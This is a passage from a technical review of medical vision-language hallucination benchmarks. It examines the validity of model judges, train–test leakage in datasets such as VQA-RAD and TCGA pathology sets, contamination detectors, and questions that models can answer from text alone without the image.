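so the vote would miss 89% of errors. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.79³ = 0.51. It is better to treat every flag as a candidate and have someone else decide whether it is a real error.

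Cecil and Freedman had medical experts and fact-checkers choose between "major error", "minor error", "no error" and "needs research" before seeing anyone else's comments. The medical experts chose "needs research" in 12% of their judgements and the fact-checkers in 35%. After seeing the comments, the experts changed their verdict from "no error" to an error in 8% of judgements. Some comments must have pointed out real mistakes, but others may just have been persuasive, so both the first and the final verdicts are worth keeping.

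Fact-checkers cost about $30 an hour, compared with $130 for the medical experts. They could use publications to settle whether pneumonia causes consolidation, but not whether a particular X-ray shows it. For medical images, benchmark builders could send disputed medical facts to fact-checkers and disputed image findings to radiologists.

### Checking a model judge against clinicians

Few teams could afford to have clinicians label 15,408 outputs, so a model judge usually does most of the sorting. HalluCXR's judge shows why a high score alone doesn't justify trusting one. Wang and Li compared its labels with their own on 210 outputs.

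| | Judge: hallucination | Judge: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: hallucination | 171 | 1 |
| Annotators: clean | 34 | 4 |

The judge's F1 score was 0.907, but a program that flagged every output would get 0.901. The judge's kappa was only 0.150. Wang and Li attribute the low kappa to the small number of clean outputs. That does lower kappa, but the judge also flagged 34 of the 38 outputs that the annotators considered clean.

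Errors like these distort the hallucination rate in a way that builders can partly correct. Let *f* be the share of outputs that the judge flags, *a* the share of hallucinating outputs that it flags, and *b* the share of clean outputs that it passes. The true rate is then

(*f* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

If a judge flags 30% of outputs, and *a* and *b* are both 90%, the true rate is 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%. For HalluCXR's judge, *a* is 99.4% and *b* is 10.5%, so the denominator is only about 0.10. A one-point difference between two models in the share flagged would then correspond to a ten-point difference in their true rates, so random error would make most comparisons unreliable.

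The evidence for the judge's severity grades is weaker still. Wang and Li report that the judge's grades were within one step of the human grades in 97.1% of cases. On a three-grade scale, a judge that always chose the middle grade would score 100% on this measure. The important figure is how often the judge and a clinician both choose the top grade.

A sound validation therefore needs enough clean outputs, and enough examples of each category, to estimate both kinds of error. Med-HallMark trained its own judge, MediHallDetector, and tested it on 300 outputs. The judge matched the human label for 85.71% of critical hallucinations. All but one of the published figures for this category are multiples of one-seventh, so the sample probably contained only seven critical hallucinations. The judge also matched just 70.45% of the correct statements, so it labelled about three in ten of them as some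 kind of hallucination. It gave the same verdict in three rounds 93.88% of the time, but that doesn't show the verdicts were correct.

Error classifiers should be tested on real model outputs. Ray and colleagues trained a classifier for each of their eight error types and reported an average F1 of 97.81%. To get enough examples, they had GPT-4V insert errors into correct answers. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own, so the classifiers could score much lower on ordinary outputs.

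Builders should keep the judge's verdicts out of the reference used to test it. In Cecil and Freedman's study, a GPT-5 judge's verdicts helped determine which sections the adjudicators reviewed. The judge had a precision of 90% and a recall of 71% against the reference that included the medical experts' decisions. When they reran the judge and used outputs that had played no part in the selection, the median precision fell to 82% and the median recall to 67%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had reviewed. Unadjudicated human labels can be misleading too. The judge's original verdicts had a precision of 2% when measured against only the sections on which all the first-round annotators agreed.

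The best way to test the judge on a medical image benchmark would be to have two clinicians independently label the same outputs, seeing the images but not the judge's verdicts, and have a third settle their disagreements. The builders could then compare the judge's agreement with each clinician to the clinicians' agreement with each other, as Yang and colleagues did with their annotators. They should do this separately for each error type and each tested model, because a judge may rate outputs more favorably when they resemble its own.

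Benchmark builders should also check whether explanations change the judge's verdicts. When Nguyen and colleagues added explanations written by clinicians to their statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall for false statements fell from 88% to 70%. Explanations written by a language model didn't cause this drop in Gemini, but they reduced Med-Flamingo's recall from 84% to 24%. A judge that grades a VLM's full answer routinely processes this kind of text, so builders should compare its verdicts on the same claims with and without the surrounding explanation.

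## Test items that models have already seen

Hallucination benchmarks assume that models have not seen the test items before, which is often doubtful because benchmark builders and model developers draw on the same public collections. For example, MedHEval and Wu and colleagues' probes both reuse images from VQA-RAD. A judge can tell whether a model's statement about an X-ray is true, but not whether the model based it on the image or on memorized training data.

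### Four kinds of leakage

Leakage is any link between the training data and the test data that makes the test easier than new cases would be. Its most direct form is contamination, where the training data contains benchmark items or close copies of them. A model can also benefit from leakage without having seen any test items.

| What training and test data share | Example | Effect on a hallucination score |
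|---|---|---|
| An image | One question about an X-ray is in the training split and another is in the test split | The model can recall the findings, so the rate is usually too low |
| A patient or hospital | Two slices of one tumour are in different splits | The rate may hold for familiar patients and hospitals but not for new ones |
| Benchmark items in web-scale pretraining data | A developer's web crawl includes the answer key | The model can recall answers, and outsiders can rarely check |
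| Only a source | Training and test scans come from one archive but show different patients | Habits that suit the archive pass for accurate reading |

The size of the distortion depends on how many items leaked and how much they help. If *c* is the share of leaked items, *h* the model's hallucination rate on clean items and *k* its rate on leaked ones, the measured rate is

(1 − *c*)*h* + *ck*.

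If 30% of the test items leaked into the training data, and the model hallucinates on 20% of the clean items but only 5% of the leaked ones, the measured rate is 15.5%, while the rate for new patients would be 20%.

Memorised test items can raise or lower the hallucination rate measured with probe questions. Suppose a model has memorised that the answer to a certain VQA-RAD question is "left pleural effusion". If a benchmark builder replaces that option with "none of the above", the probe becomes easier because the remembered answer is missing from the list. If the builder keeps the question but swaps in an image that shows no effusion, the model may repeat the remembered answer, which counts as a hallucination.

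Taking training and test images from the same source can hide hallucinations even if no image appears in both sets. Suppose nearly every abdominal scan in a public archive shows a tumour. A model trained on part of the archive learns to report a tumour by default, and it will usually be right on a benchmark made from the rest. In a clinic, the same model would report tumours that aren't there.

In *MedLVR*, Xi, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a medical VLM on 1.2 million questions with marked image regions. About 174,000 of these came from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of scans with outlined organs and tumours, which also supplied SLAKE's CT and MRI images. Xi and colleagues argue that the overlap is limited because their scans cover the lung, pancreas, liver and colon, whereas SLAKE mostly samples the head, neck and abdomen. This argument is weak because the pancreas,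 liver and colon are in the abdomen, and Xi and colleagues acknowledge that some slices may be in both sets.

The method raised the score on SLAKE by 2.7 points, and by an average of 5.65 points on four benchmarks with no known overlap. Leakage therefore seems unlikely to have helped much, but it could still have helped a little, since the benchmarks differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

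### VQA-RAD's split

VQA-RAD's official split, which leaves out the questions fitted into templates, has 1,797 training questions and 451 test questions. It divides the questions but not the images, so the same image can have questions in both sets. According to *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), Google's report on its Med-Gemini models, the training questions cover 313 images and the test questions cover 203. VQA-RAD has 315 images in total, so at least 201 of the 203 test images also appear in training.

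A model fine-tuned on VQA-RAD's training questions may have learned that a certain X-ray shows an effusion before it is tested on which side the effusion is on. A model that has never trained on VQA-RAD lacks this advantage, so comparing the two favours the fine-tuned model.

*ELIXR* (2023), an earlier Google paper on chest X-rays, avoided the problem by making its own split of VQA-RAD's 793 chest X-ray questions. The Med-Gemini team extended this to the head and abdominal images. Their "balanced split" has training, validation and test sets that share no images and have a similar mix of question types. They kept ELIXR's validation and test images in the new validation and test sets to compare the two models fairly. Scores on the official split and the balanced split aren't comparable, so papers should name the one they used.

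VQA-Med 2019, another set of radiology questions, shares some images with VQA-RAD. A developer who checks only VQA-RAD's own split will miss this overlap, even if the split is correct. The numbers involved are small. The Med-Gemini team removed 128 of VQA-Med 2019's 12,792 training questions because of the overlap, and *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) removed four images from its test set of 500.

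Newer datasets often assign whole images, rather than individual questions, to the training or test set. *MedAD-R1* (2026), for instance, splits its 38,422 images and 130,146 questions so that all the questions about an image stay in the same set. This prevents an image from appearing in both sets, as happens in VQA-RAD, but two images of the same patient can still end up in different sets.

### Shared patients and shared hospitals

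Researchers can measure patient overlap exactly in digital pathology, because most public benchmarks use slides from one collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Each slide's barcode identifies the hospital, the patient and the slide. In July 2026, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues) used these barcodes to compare eight training sets with four benchmarks.

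The WSI-Bench training set includes 92.3% of the patients in the benchmark SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, all of those in the WSI-VQA test set, and 83.1% of those in WSI-Bench's own test set. Other pairs of training set and benchmark overlap much less, and one training set, SlideInstruction+, shares no patients with any of the four benchmarks.

Removing shared patients can leave shared hospitals.

| Training set | Benchmark | Shared patients | Shared hospitals |
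|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA, training part | WSI-VQA, test part | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench-VQA-TCGA | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA, test part | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench-VQA-TCGA | 0% | 11.0% |

The hospital a slide comes from matters because each laboratory stains and scans tissue a little differently. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the hospital from the output of two pathology image encoders. Given one slide from a hospital and one from elsewhere, the classifier would rank the first as more likely to come from that hospital about 95.5% of the time with one encoder and 98.0% with the other. A VLM built on such an encoder could learn that one hospital's shade of stain usually comes with a certain cancer. It would then give the right diagnosis for slides from that hospital, but might wrongly give the same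 diagnosis for slides from a new hospital with a similar stain.

It is less clear how much the overlap raises scores. Zhang and colleagues tested WSI-LLaVA, a model trained on WSI-Bench, on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA and compared its scores for patients who were in its training data with its scores for patients who weren't. In four subsets, the model scored 3.4 to 7.5 points higher for patients in its training data. Zhang and colleagues call the subsets independent, but one of them, a pool of two cancer types, contains another.

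The largest gap comes from a comparison with only 14 items about unfamiliar patients, so one answer changes the score on those items by about seven points. In the biggest comparison, the model correctly answered 65.9% of 325 items about familiar patients and 62.1% of 58 items about unfamiliar ones. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −10 to +17 points. If the 3.8-point gap is real, an overlap of 92.3% would raise the overall score by about 3.5 points.

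Comparing published scores also doesn't establish whether patient overlap between training and test data raises a model's score. On the same benchmark, WSI-LLaVA has a reported score of 82.5%, but SlideChat scored 81.2% with no shared patients, and PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5% with an overlap of 94.3%.

In October 2026, Vangala, Guda and colleagues reported severe leakage in public collections of brain-tumour MRI scans in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. These are classification data, so each image has a label such as "glioma" or "no tumour" but no question. In the most widely used collection, 460 of 1,600 test images (28.8%) have a near-identical image in the training set. In another, 22.3% of the test images are exact copies of training files. About 83% of the second collection also appears in the first, so researchers who train on one and "validate externally" on the other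 are mostly testing on training images.

Near-duplicate checks can't detect that two different slices show the same tumour, so Vangala and colleagues traced images back to an original release that includes patient ID numbers. They could trace only 201 of the 1,600 test images. Of those, 192 (95.5%) came from patients who were also in the training set.

Removing all 460 duplicates barely changed the scores of the nine types of neural network, with balanced accuracy rising by 0.9 points on average. The networks evidently didn't gain much from having seen those images, perhaps because they trained too briefly to memorise them or because the task has easier cues. A program given only file properties, such as image dimensions and compression settings, separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 98.9% for the best network. The "no tumour" images came from a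 different source, so a file's origin is a strong clue to its label. The networks didn't have access to the file properties, but pixels can also reflect where an image came from.

Deleting duplicates would not remove that clue. If a benchmark builder turned these labels into questions, a VLM fine-tuned on the training images could correctly answer that there is a tumour by recognising the image's source, and then invent the tumour's location.

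### Four ways to look for leakage from pretraining

Barcodes and patient numbers help only when the training data are known. Developers pretrain VLMs on web-scale collections that they rarely publish in full, so outsiders must look for indirect signs. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tried four detectors in June 2026 on InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CheXagent-8b and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using the test questions of VQA-RAD, PathVQA and the English part of SLAKE.

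| Detector | What it looks for | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Image near-neighbours | A journal figure almost identical to a test image | A distance below 0.0180 or 0.0154, depending on the encoder |
| Order exchangeability | A better fit to the published order of the questions than to shuffled orders | p below 0.01 |
| Min-K%++ | Reference answers that one model predicts far better than the others do | A lead of more than 100 on over 5% of questions |
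| Agreement between models | Two models that find the same questions unusually easy | More than about ten times the overlap expected by chance |

#### Image near-neighbours

An image encoder produces similar numbers for similar images. Xu and colleagues encoded every test image and 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, then measured the distance from each test image to the closest figure. To set the threshold for a match, they measured the distance from each of 5,000 figures to its nearest neighbour and chose the value that only 1% of these distances fell below. As a control, they ran 2,000 paintings and 2,000 everyday photographs through the same procedure, and none matched.

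One encoder flagged 19 of the 96 SLAKE images (19.8%), and a stricter encoder flagged four (4.2%). Xu and colleagues contrast the 19.8% with a rate below 0.9% for VQA-RAD, but that rate comes from the stricter encoder. When the same encoder is used for both datasets, the rates are 19.8% for SLAKE and 4.9% for VQA-RAD, or 4.2% and below 0.9% with the stricter encoder. SLAKE's rate is therefore roughly four or five times as high as VQA-RAD's, instead of about twenty times. This comparison is still rough because the SLAKE rates are percentages of images and the VQA-RAD rates are percentages of questions.

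Xu and colleagues then compared all 20 SLAKE images that either encoder had flagged with their closest figures. In 19 pairs, the images showed different patients from the same view, such as two chest X-rays taken from the front. The other pair might be a true duplicate. Two of the figures were each the closest match for two SLAKE images, as we would expect from lookalikes rather than copies.

Most of these false alarms come from the threshold, which was based on a varied sample of figures. Chest X-rays look far more alike than medical figures in general, so X-rays from two different patients can easily fall below it. Vangala and colleagues saw the same problem with a standard image-matching method, which flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that had no duplicates. A benchmark builder therefore needs a control set of the same kind of scan, because paintings and photographs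 are too easy to tell apart. Xu and colleagues reviewed the pairs themselves, so a radiologist might judge some of them differently.

The flagged images gave the models no consistent advantage. Xu and colleagues compared the probability that each model assigned to the reference answers for 247 questions about flagged images and 814 other questions. Two models did slightly better on the questions about flagged images and two did slightly worse.

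#### Order exchangeability

If a model has never seen a benchmark, the published order of the questions should fit its predictions no better than a random order. Xu and colleagues compared the published order with 10,000 shuffles. If *n* of the shuffles fit at least as well, the p-value is

(1 + *n*) / 10,001.

Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005 on SLAKE, which means only about four shuffles did as well as the published order. Xu and colleagues ran 27 such tests, so some low values could occur by chance. Multiplying the p-value by 27 to correct for this gives 0.0135, which is still fairly strong evidence.

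LLaVA-OneVision also had a low p-value on PathVQA (0.002), but so did BLIP-2 (0.0016), a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical VQA. PathVQA's file groups questions by source, and Xu and colleagues conclude that this grouping caused both results. A second general model, InstructBLIP, showed no effect, so the explanation is plausible but not certain.

All four models tested positive for contamination on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, as did MedGemma-4B, but BLIP-2 did not. Xu and colleagues recommend treating this copy as contaminated. It contains only a training split, so developers who trained on it broke no rule, but others could still test models on it without knowing it was training data.

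There is reason to doubt the result, however. When Xu and colleagues sorted the questions by answer length, the same five models tested positive and BLIP-2 again did not. Nobody is likely to have trained a model on the questions in that order, so the test can evidently react to patterns in a file that are unrelated to training. Xu and colleagues can also repeat the shuffles from one saved number per question, without rerunning the model, which suggests that the models never processed the questions in sequence. If so, the test detects whether easy answers cluster in the file rather than whether a model has memorised the order. BLIP-2 may have tested negative only because different answers are easy for it.

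#### Min-K%++ and agreement between models

Min-K%++ scores a reference answer using the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. For each token, it takes the model's log-probability, subtracts the mean log-probability of all the tokens the model could have produced at that point, and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the lowest 20% of these values. Training on an answer tends to raise its score, because training makes even the unusual words more probable.

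Some answers, such as "yes", are easy for any model, so Xu and colleagues subtracted the median score of the other three models. On SLAKE, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision were more than 100 points ahead of that median on about 24% of the questions. The two models had identical lists of the 25 easiest SLAKE questions, whereas chance would produce an average overlap of 0.59 questions (25² / 1,061).

Results from a third model, BLIP-2, weaken what looks like clear evidence that the first two had trained on SLAKE. When Xu and colleagues added BLIP-2, it was more than 100 points ahead on 19.8% of the questions, and its 25 easiest questions were the same 25. BLIP-2 came out after SLAKE, so we can't rule out that it had seen the benchmark, but a simpler explanation fits all three models. As an invented example, suppose the models get the following scores on an easy yes-or-no question that none of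 them has seen.

| Model | Score | Median of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20 | 1,000 | −980 |
| InternVL3 | 30 | 1,000 | −970 |
| CheXagent | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |

CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision look contaminated only because the other two models score much lower on this kind of question. If BLIP-2 is added with a score of 1,000, the median of the others becomes 515 for each of the three high-scoring models, so all three lead by 485 points. Similarly, in the real data, CheXagent's largest lead fell by half, from 3,398 to 1,697, once BLIP-2 was included. Xu and colleagues also simulated a group of models that had seen none of the questions, and the high-scoring models led by more than 100 points on 30.7% of the questions.

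The same difference in scale explains the matching lists. Most of the questions on them have short answers, such as "yes" or the name of an organ, and are easy for any model that tends to give high probabilities. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision may still have trained on SLAKE, but neither detector can show that they did.

### Why a clean result doesn't prove absence

VQA-RAD passed the image test and the order test for all four models, and Xu and colleagues recommend it as the safer choice. But they searched for its images only among journal figures, and the images come from the open MedPix archive, where a developer could have collected them directly. A model fine-tuned on the official training split would also have seen nearly every test image.

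The order test can miss contamination if a developer shuffled the questions before training or included only some of them. A model that memorised 20 of VQA-RAD's 451 test questions would probably pass, because the test relies on a pattern across the whole file. The text-based detectors also need the probability that a model assigns to a given answer. Commercial services often don't provide this, so the most widely used models are the hardest to check.

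Matching by identifier is more exact but finds only images that still have their identifiers, so Zhang and colleagues describe their overlap figures as a lower bound. They also couldn't examine the data used to train the image encoders before the VLMs' own training began.

A contamination check that finds nothing is most useful when the benchmark's builder also reports how much contamination it could have detected. Builders could measure this by training small models on different known shares of the benchmark and finding the smallest share the detector flags.

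### New questions about old images

Writing new questions doesn't help much if the images are old. *M3CoTBench* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning, takes all its images from 55 public datasets. Its questions were new in January 2026, but a model may already have trained on the images with their original labels. If it learned that a certain scan shows a glioma, it can answer any new question about the diagnosis from memory.

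Drawing test items only from official test splits reduces the risk that a model has already seen them. *A Vision–language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for most of its new comparison questions, which draw on MIMIC-CXR and several other collections. This keeps those test images out of the training data for the paper's own model, but some developers of other models may have trained on everything they could download, including the test images. The risk is greatest for MIMIC-CXR, because each study comes with a report that contains many of the answers.

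Altering old items to provoke hallucinations has the same weakness. A false-premise question about a VQA-RAD image is new, but a model that has memorized the image's findings can reject the premise without using the image. Builders who reuse public images should at least list the source of each one, so that others can compare a model's results on images known to be in its training data with its results on the rest.

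### Private sets, new images and hidden markers

A private test set is the most direct defence if both the images and the answers are private. *Sage-Med* (2026) reports results on 13 private benchmarks and names the hospital behind each. One is a set of 2,000 ear images from Shenzhen University General Hospital. But another, a set of 133 PET/CT cases, uses public images. Physicians wrote new reports for them, so a model can't have memorised the reference text, but it may have been trained on the scans.

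Keeping the test items secret also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key, which is a serious drawback because many public keys contain errors. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of the items with their answers and keep the rest private. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of split for pathology, with developers uploading their models to an isolated server that limits how often they can submit. Without a limit, a developer could try many versions of a model and keep whichever happened to score best. However, few companies would upload their strongest models, and sending the private images to the companies instead would reveal the test items.

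Newly acquired images are safer than old images with new questions, since no earlier web crawl can contain them. But they are expensive, because a hospital has to approve their use, remove patient details and find clinicians to write the answers. *MedPMC* (2026), which trains models on journal figures, uses 10,524 dermatology images from the Yale New Haven health system as a separate check. These images weren't new, but they were never part of the journal collection, which rules out copying from that source. A builder who wants to test how a model handles an unfamiliar hospital also needs to confirm that the hospital contributed no training data.

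Hidden markers in a test set can reveal that a developer trained on it. Xu and colleagues describe DyePack, a method that mixes special items into a benchmark before release and then checks whether models respond to them. For example, a builder could add ten meaningless images, each with four options, and pick the "correct" option at random. A model that had never seen the answer key would match at least eight of the ten only about 0.04% of the time, so such a score would be strong evidence of training on the test set.

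Markers don't prevent leakage, and a developer who notices them can delete them. They also can't show whether a model trained on the images from another source, and nobody can add them to a benchmark that is already public. In a medical benchmark, the markers should be obvious nonsense, because training on a believable false answer could teach a model to hallucinate.

### Delayed release and date cut-offs

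A builder can also test current models before publishing the items, which keeps those models' scores fairly safe from contamination. But a model released a year later may have trained on the published items, so if it appears to hallucinate less than the earlier models, the improvement could be partly memorization. Keeping some items unpublished for the later test would help to separate memorization from a real fall in hallucination.

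A date cut-off limits a benchmark to material that first appeared after a model's training data ended. Chanda, Wies and colleagues applied one carefully to DermCaseQA, a set of questions about skin diseases, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). They began with 1,372 case reports from PubMed Central published in 2025 or later.

The recorded year is often that of the printed issue, and a report may have been online long before. Chanda and colleagues therefore looked up when each report first became public, including as an early online version or preprint. They ignored submission and acceptance dates because the text was still private then. This removed 96 reports (7.0%) that had been public before January 1, 2025, all of which a filter on the recorded year would have kept.

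Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the remaining reports as short cases without the diagnosis and then screened the results. It removed 477 of the 1,538 draft questions, 457 of them because the text gave away the answer. Another 63 were also removed because they came from reports that had failed the date check, leaving 998 questions from 893 reports.

DermCaseQA has no images, and its screening kept only questions that a model could answer without a figure, so it isn't a medical VQA benchmark and can't measure hallucinations about images. It also can't show how much leakage raises scores on older benchmarks. On the questions that Chanda and colleagues used to compare models, GPT-5 scored 92.7% on older dermatology questions and 77.1% on DermCaseQA. But the older questions are multiple-choice and the new ones require free-text answers, which is harder whether or not a model has seen the material.

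Their dating method would work for images if the builder also searched for earlier copies of each figure, as well as earlier versions of the text. A case report from 2025 may include a scan that its authors had already posted in a teaching archive or used in an earlier article, and *MedPMC* notes that the same image can recur in preprints, journals, repositories and benchmarks. The cut-off date also has to move forward as new models are released. January 2025 was late enough for the five models that Chanda and colleagues tested, but training data from 2025 or later may include the same reports.

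## Questions that can be answered without the image

A model can sometimes answer a test item without the image, even if it hasn't memorised the item. Suppose a question reads: "A 72-year-old man with heart failure has swollen ankles and is short of breath. What does his chest X-ray show?" The options are pneumothorax, rib fracture, lung abscess, and bilateral pleural effusions with an enlarged heart. A medical student could pick the last option without seeing the X-ray, and so can a language model. The model would then get credit for reading the X-ray without hallucinating, although the item didn't test whether it could do so.

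### Five kinds of shortcut

A single-modality shortcut lets a model answer a question correctly from one kind of input, usually the text, when the question's writer meant the model to use the image too. These shortcuts can come from five sources.

| Source of the cue | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease frequency | Most images in the set show disease, so "yes" is usually right | Score a model that always gives the same answer |
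| Wording of the question | "How large is the effusion?" reveals that there is one | Remove the image |
| Clinical history | Heart failure and swollen ankles suggest effusions | Remove the image, then the history as well |
| Form of the options | The correct option is the longest and most detailed | Show only the options |
| Text or arrows in the image | An arrow points to the lesion | Erase the mark and keep the rest of the image |

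Removing the image can't reveal a cue inside it, because an arrow disappears along with everything else.

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedQA-MM* that a chest tube can be the finding the question asks about, an arrow can define the task, and a patient's age can be necessary for the diagnosis. Doctors usually know the history when they read an X-ray, so a question that mentions heart failure is a fair test of diagnosis, but it is a poor test of hallucination because a model will answer "effusions" whether or not it reads the X-ray.

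Wang and colleagues looked for cues to the answer in 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets, including the *NEJM* and *JAMA* quizzes. Of the 13,940 images, 4,970 had arrows or other added marks. Text inside the image revealed or strongly suggested the answer in only 65 questions, and a device or surgical material did so in only nine. When they erased arrows and similar marks for 200 questions, average accuracy changed little, ranging from a gain of 0.2 points for the MedGemma models to a loss of 1.8 points for the Qwen3.5 models. The text of the questions helps models much more than these visual cues do.

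### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran text-only tests on Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, using three medical benchmarks and three general ones. They removed the images, left the prompts unchanged and didn't tell the models that anything was missing. For each model and benchmark they calculated a mirage score:

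accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks had some of the highest scores.

This ratio overstates the problem because it ignores chance. The VQA-RAD questions in the study are all yes-or-no, so a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 50 / 75 = 67%, even though it used no shortcut. Subtracting chance accuracy from both scores first is fairer. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has expert-level questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them. Its mirage score is 67%, but after subtracting the 20% expected from chance, it kept 23.9 of 45.5 points without images, or about 52%.

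Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM. The model answered 758 of the 2,000 questions correctly without images (37.9%), and adding images raised its accuracy by 39.9 points.

Models taking a text-only test often don't mention that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues sent leading models 200 questions without the images, and all the models answered without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke in the left half of the brain on an MRI scan it had not been given. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage rather than a hallucination, because the model invents a whole image instead of a detail. But the description is still an unsupported statement about the patient,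 so a hallucination benchmark should count it.

How much the text helps varies widely between benchmarks. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, found that removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* quizzes, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* quizzes. They then picked 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, many of which ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer.

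The options must have supplied part of GPT-5's advantage, because its text-only accuracy fell to 20% when Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. One possible reason is that quiz writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so the option with most in common with the others is a good guess. Another is that GPT-5 remembered the original sets of options, since the quizzes are online. Shuffling the options also lowered its text-only score, from 37.7% to 32.0%, but that is a difference of only ten questions and could be partly noise.

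Wang and colleagues gave open models different parts of each item to separate the contributions of the question, the options and the image. Their averages cover 13 configurations, counting a model's reasoning and ordinary modes separately.

| What the model received | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
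| Options only | 29.71% |
| Nothing (chance) | about 22% |

The image adds 14 points if the model has only the options, but less than nine if it also has the question. The question and the image evidently supply much of the same information.

These averages are hard to reconcile with the results for individual models, perhaps because the averages use a different mix of modes. Wang and colleagues list 13 open models separately, and these average 52.4% with full input, 46.5% with text only and 27.7% with options only. In both sets of figures, the models keep 86% to 89% of their accuracy without images. GPT-5.4, which isn't in the averages, scored 73.3% with images and about 61.6% without them.

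### What a model can learn from text alone

Text-only scores from ordinary models can understate how predictable an answer key is, because those models haven't been trained on the patterns left by the people or programs that wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to choose answers using only the options, features such as the length of each option, and the dataset's name. On MedThinkVQA, which has five options per question, it was right 57.8% of the time. Simply choosing the longest option would score nearly twice the 20% expected from chance, because the correct option is longer than all the others in 38.5% of the questions.

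Asadi and colleagues did the same with ReXVQA, whose questions GPT-4o wrote from radiology reports. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter text-only model on 100,000 of its training questions, without the images. On unseen test questions, the model beat all the leading VLMs in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The model had 100,000 examples to learn from of how GPT-4o words a finding taken from a report and how it words an invented one. The radiologists had none, so the result doesn't mean that the model knows more radiology than they do. The human scores may also be imprecise, because ReXVQA's own reader study was small. But the result is strong evidence that a model can predict much of ReXVQA's answer key from the text. A high score from a VLM trained on ReXVQA is therefore weak evidence that it can read X-rays. It is less clear how far the problem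 extends to VLMs that weren't trained on ReXVQA, because they may not know these wording patterns.

### Why asking a model to guess gives a lower score

Many benchmark builders run a text-only test by telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on MedXpertQA-MM, the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA and the general academic benchmark MMMU-Pro. Overall accuracy was lower on all three when the model was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower with guessing in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher in five.

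Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model answers in two different ways. When told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the stated facts. Otherwise, it may answer as if there were an image and describe a plausible one, and that description can draw on patterns that the model wouldn't give as reasons. For example, a model asked to guess a diagnosis may choose the most common disease, but when asked what a scan shows, it may describe the rare disease that questions in this style usually feature. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred this from the scores and didn't study what happens inside the model.

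The results could have simpler explanations. The guessing prompt kept the instruction to answer from the image, then added a statement that the image had been removed and a request for a reason. Any of these could affect accuracy, as could refusals if the scoring counted them as wrong. A cleaner comparison would change only the sentence about the missing image and report refusals separately.

Silent removal is still the better way to screen questions because it finds more that a model can answer from the text, but it doesn't show how the model answers them. The prompts named the benchmark, and including the name raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This suggests that memorised items or familiar patterns from training also helped.

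### Repairing the options

A cue can predict the right answer without influencing a model. To test for such influence, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 edit the options while keeping the same correct answer, then compared accuracy on the original and edited versions. They ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version.

| Cue | Edit | Questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest | Lengthen one or two wrong options | 306 | −6.58 points |
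| Only the correct option specifies something such as a location or direction | Reword the options to remove the contrast | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options use words like "always" or "only" | Make them less absolute | 101 | −3.50 points |

After the edits, models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions confusing, errors should have spread across all the wrong options. Shortening the correct option also made models less likely to choose it. These results are good evidence that length matters, although a longer option can also be more specific and so more believable. Five medical annotators reviewed 150 of the edits and found none invalid, with minor concerns about eight.

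The effect on a whole benchmark is small. A 6.58-point drop on 306 questions is about 20 answers, or 0.26% of the 7,706 questions. Even if the same drop applied to all 1,664 questions whose correct option is the longest, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.4 points. Text-only accuracy is about 32 points above chance, so most of that margin must come from the clinical history, knowledge of which diseases are likely, memorised items and other cues. Fixing the options is worthwhile, but it won't make a benchmark depend on its images.

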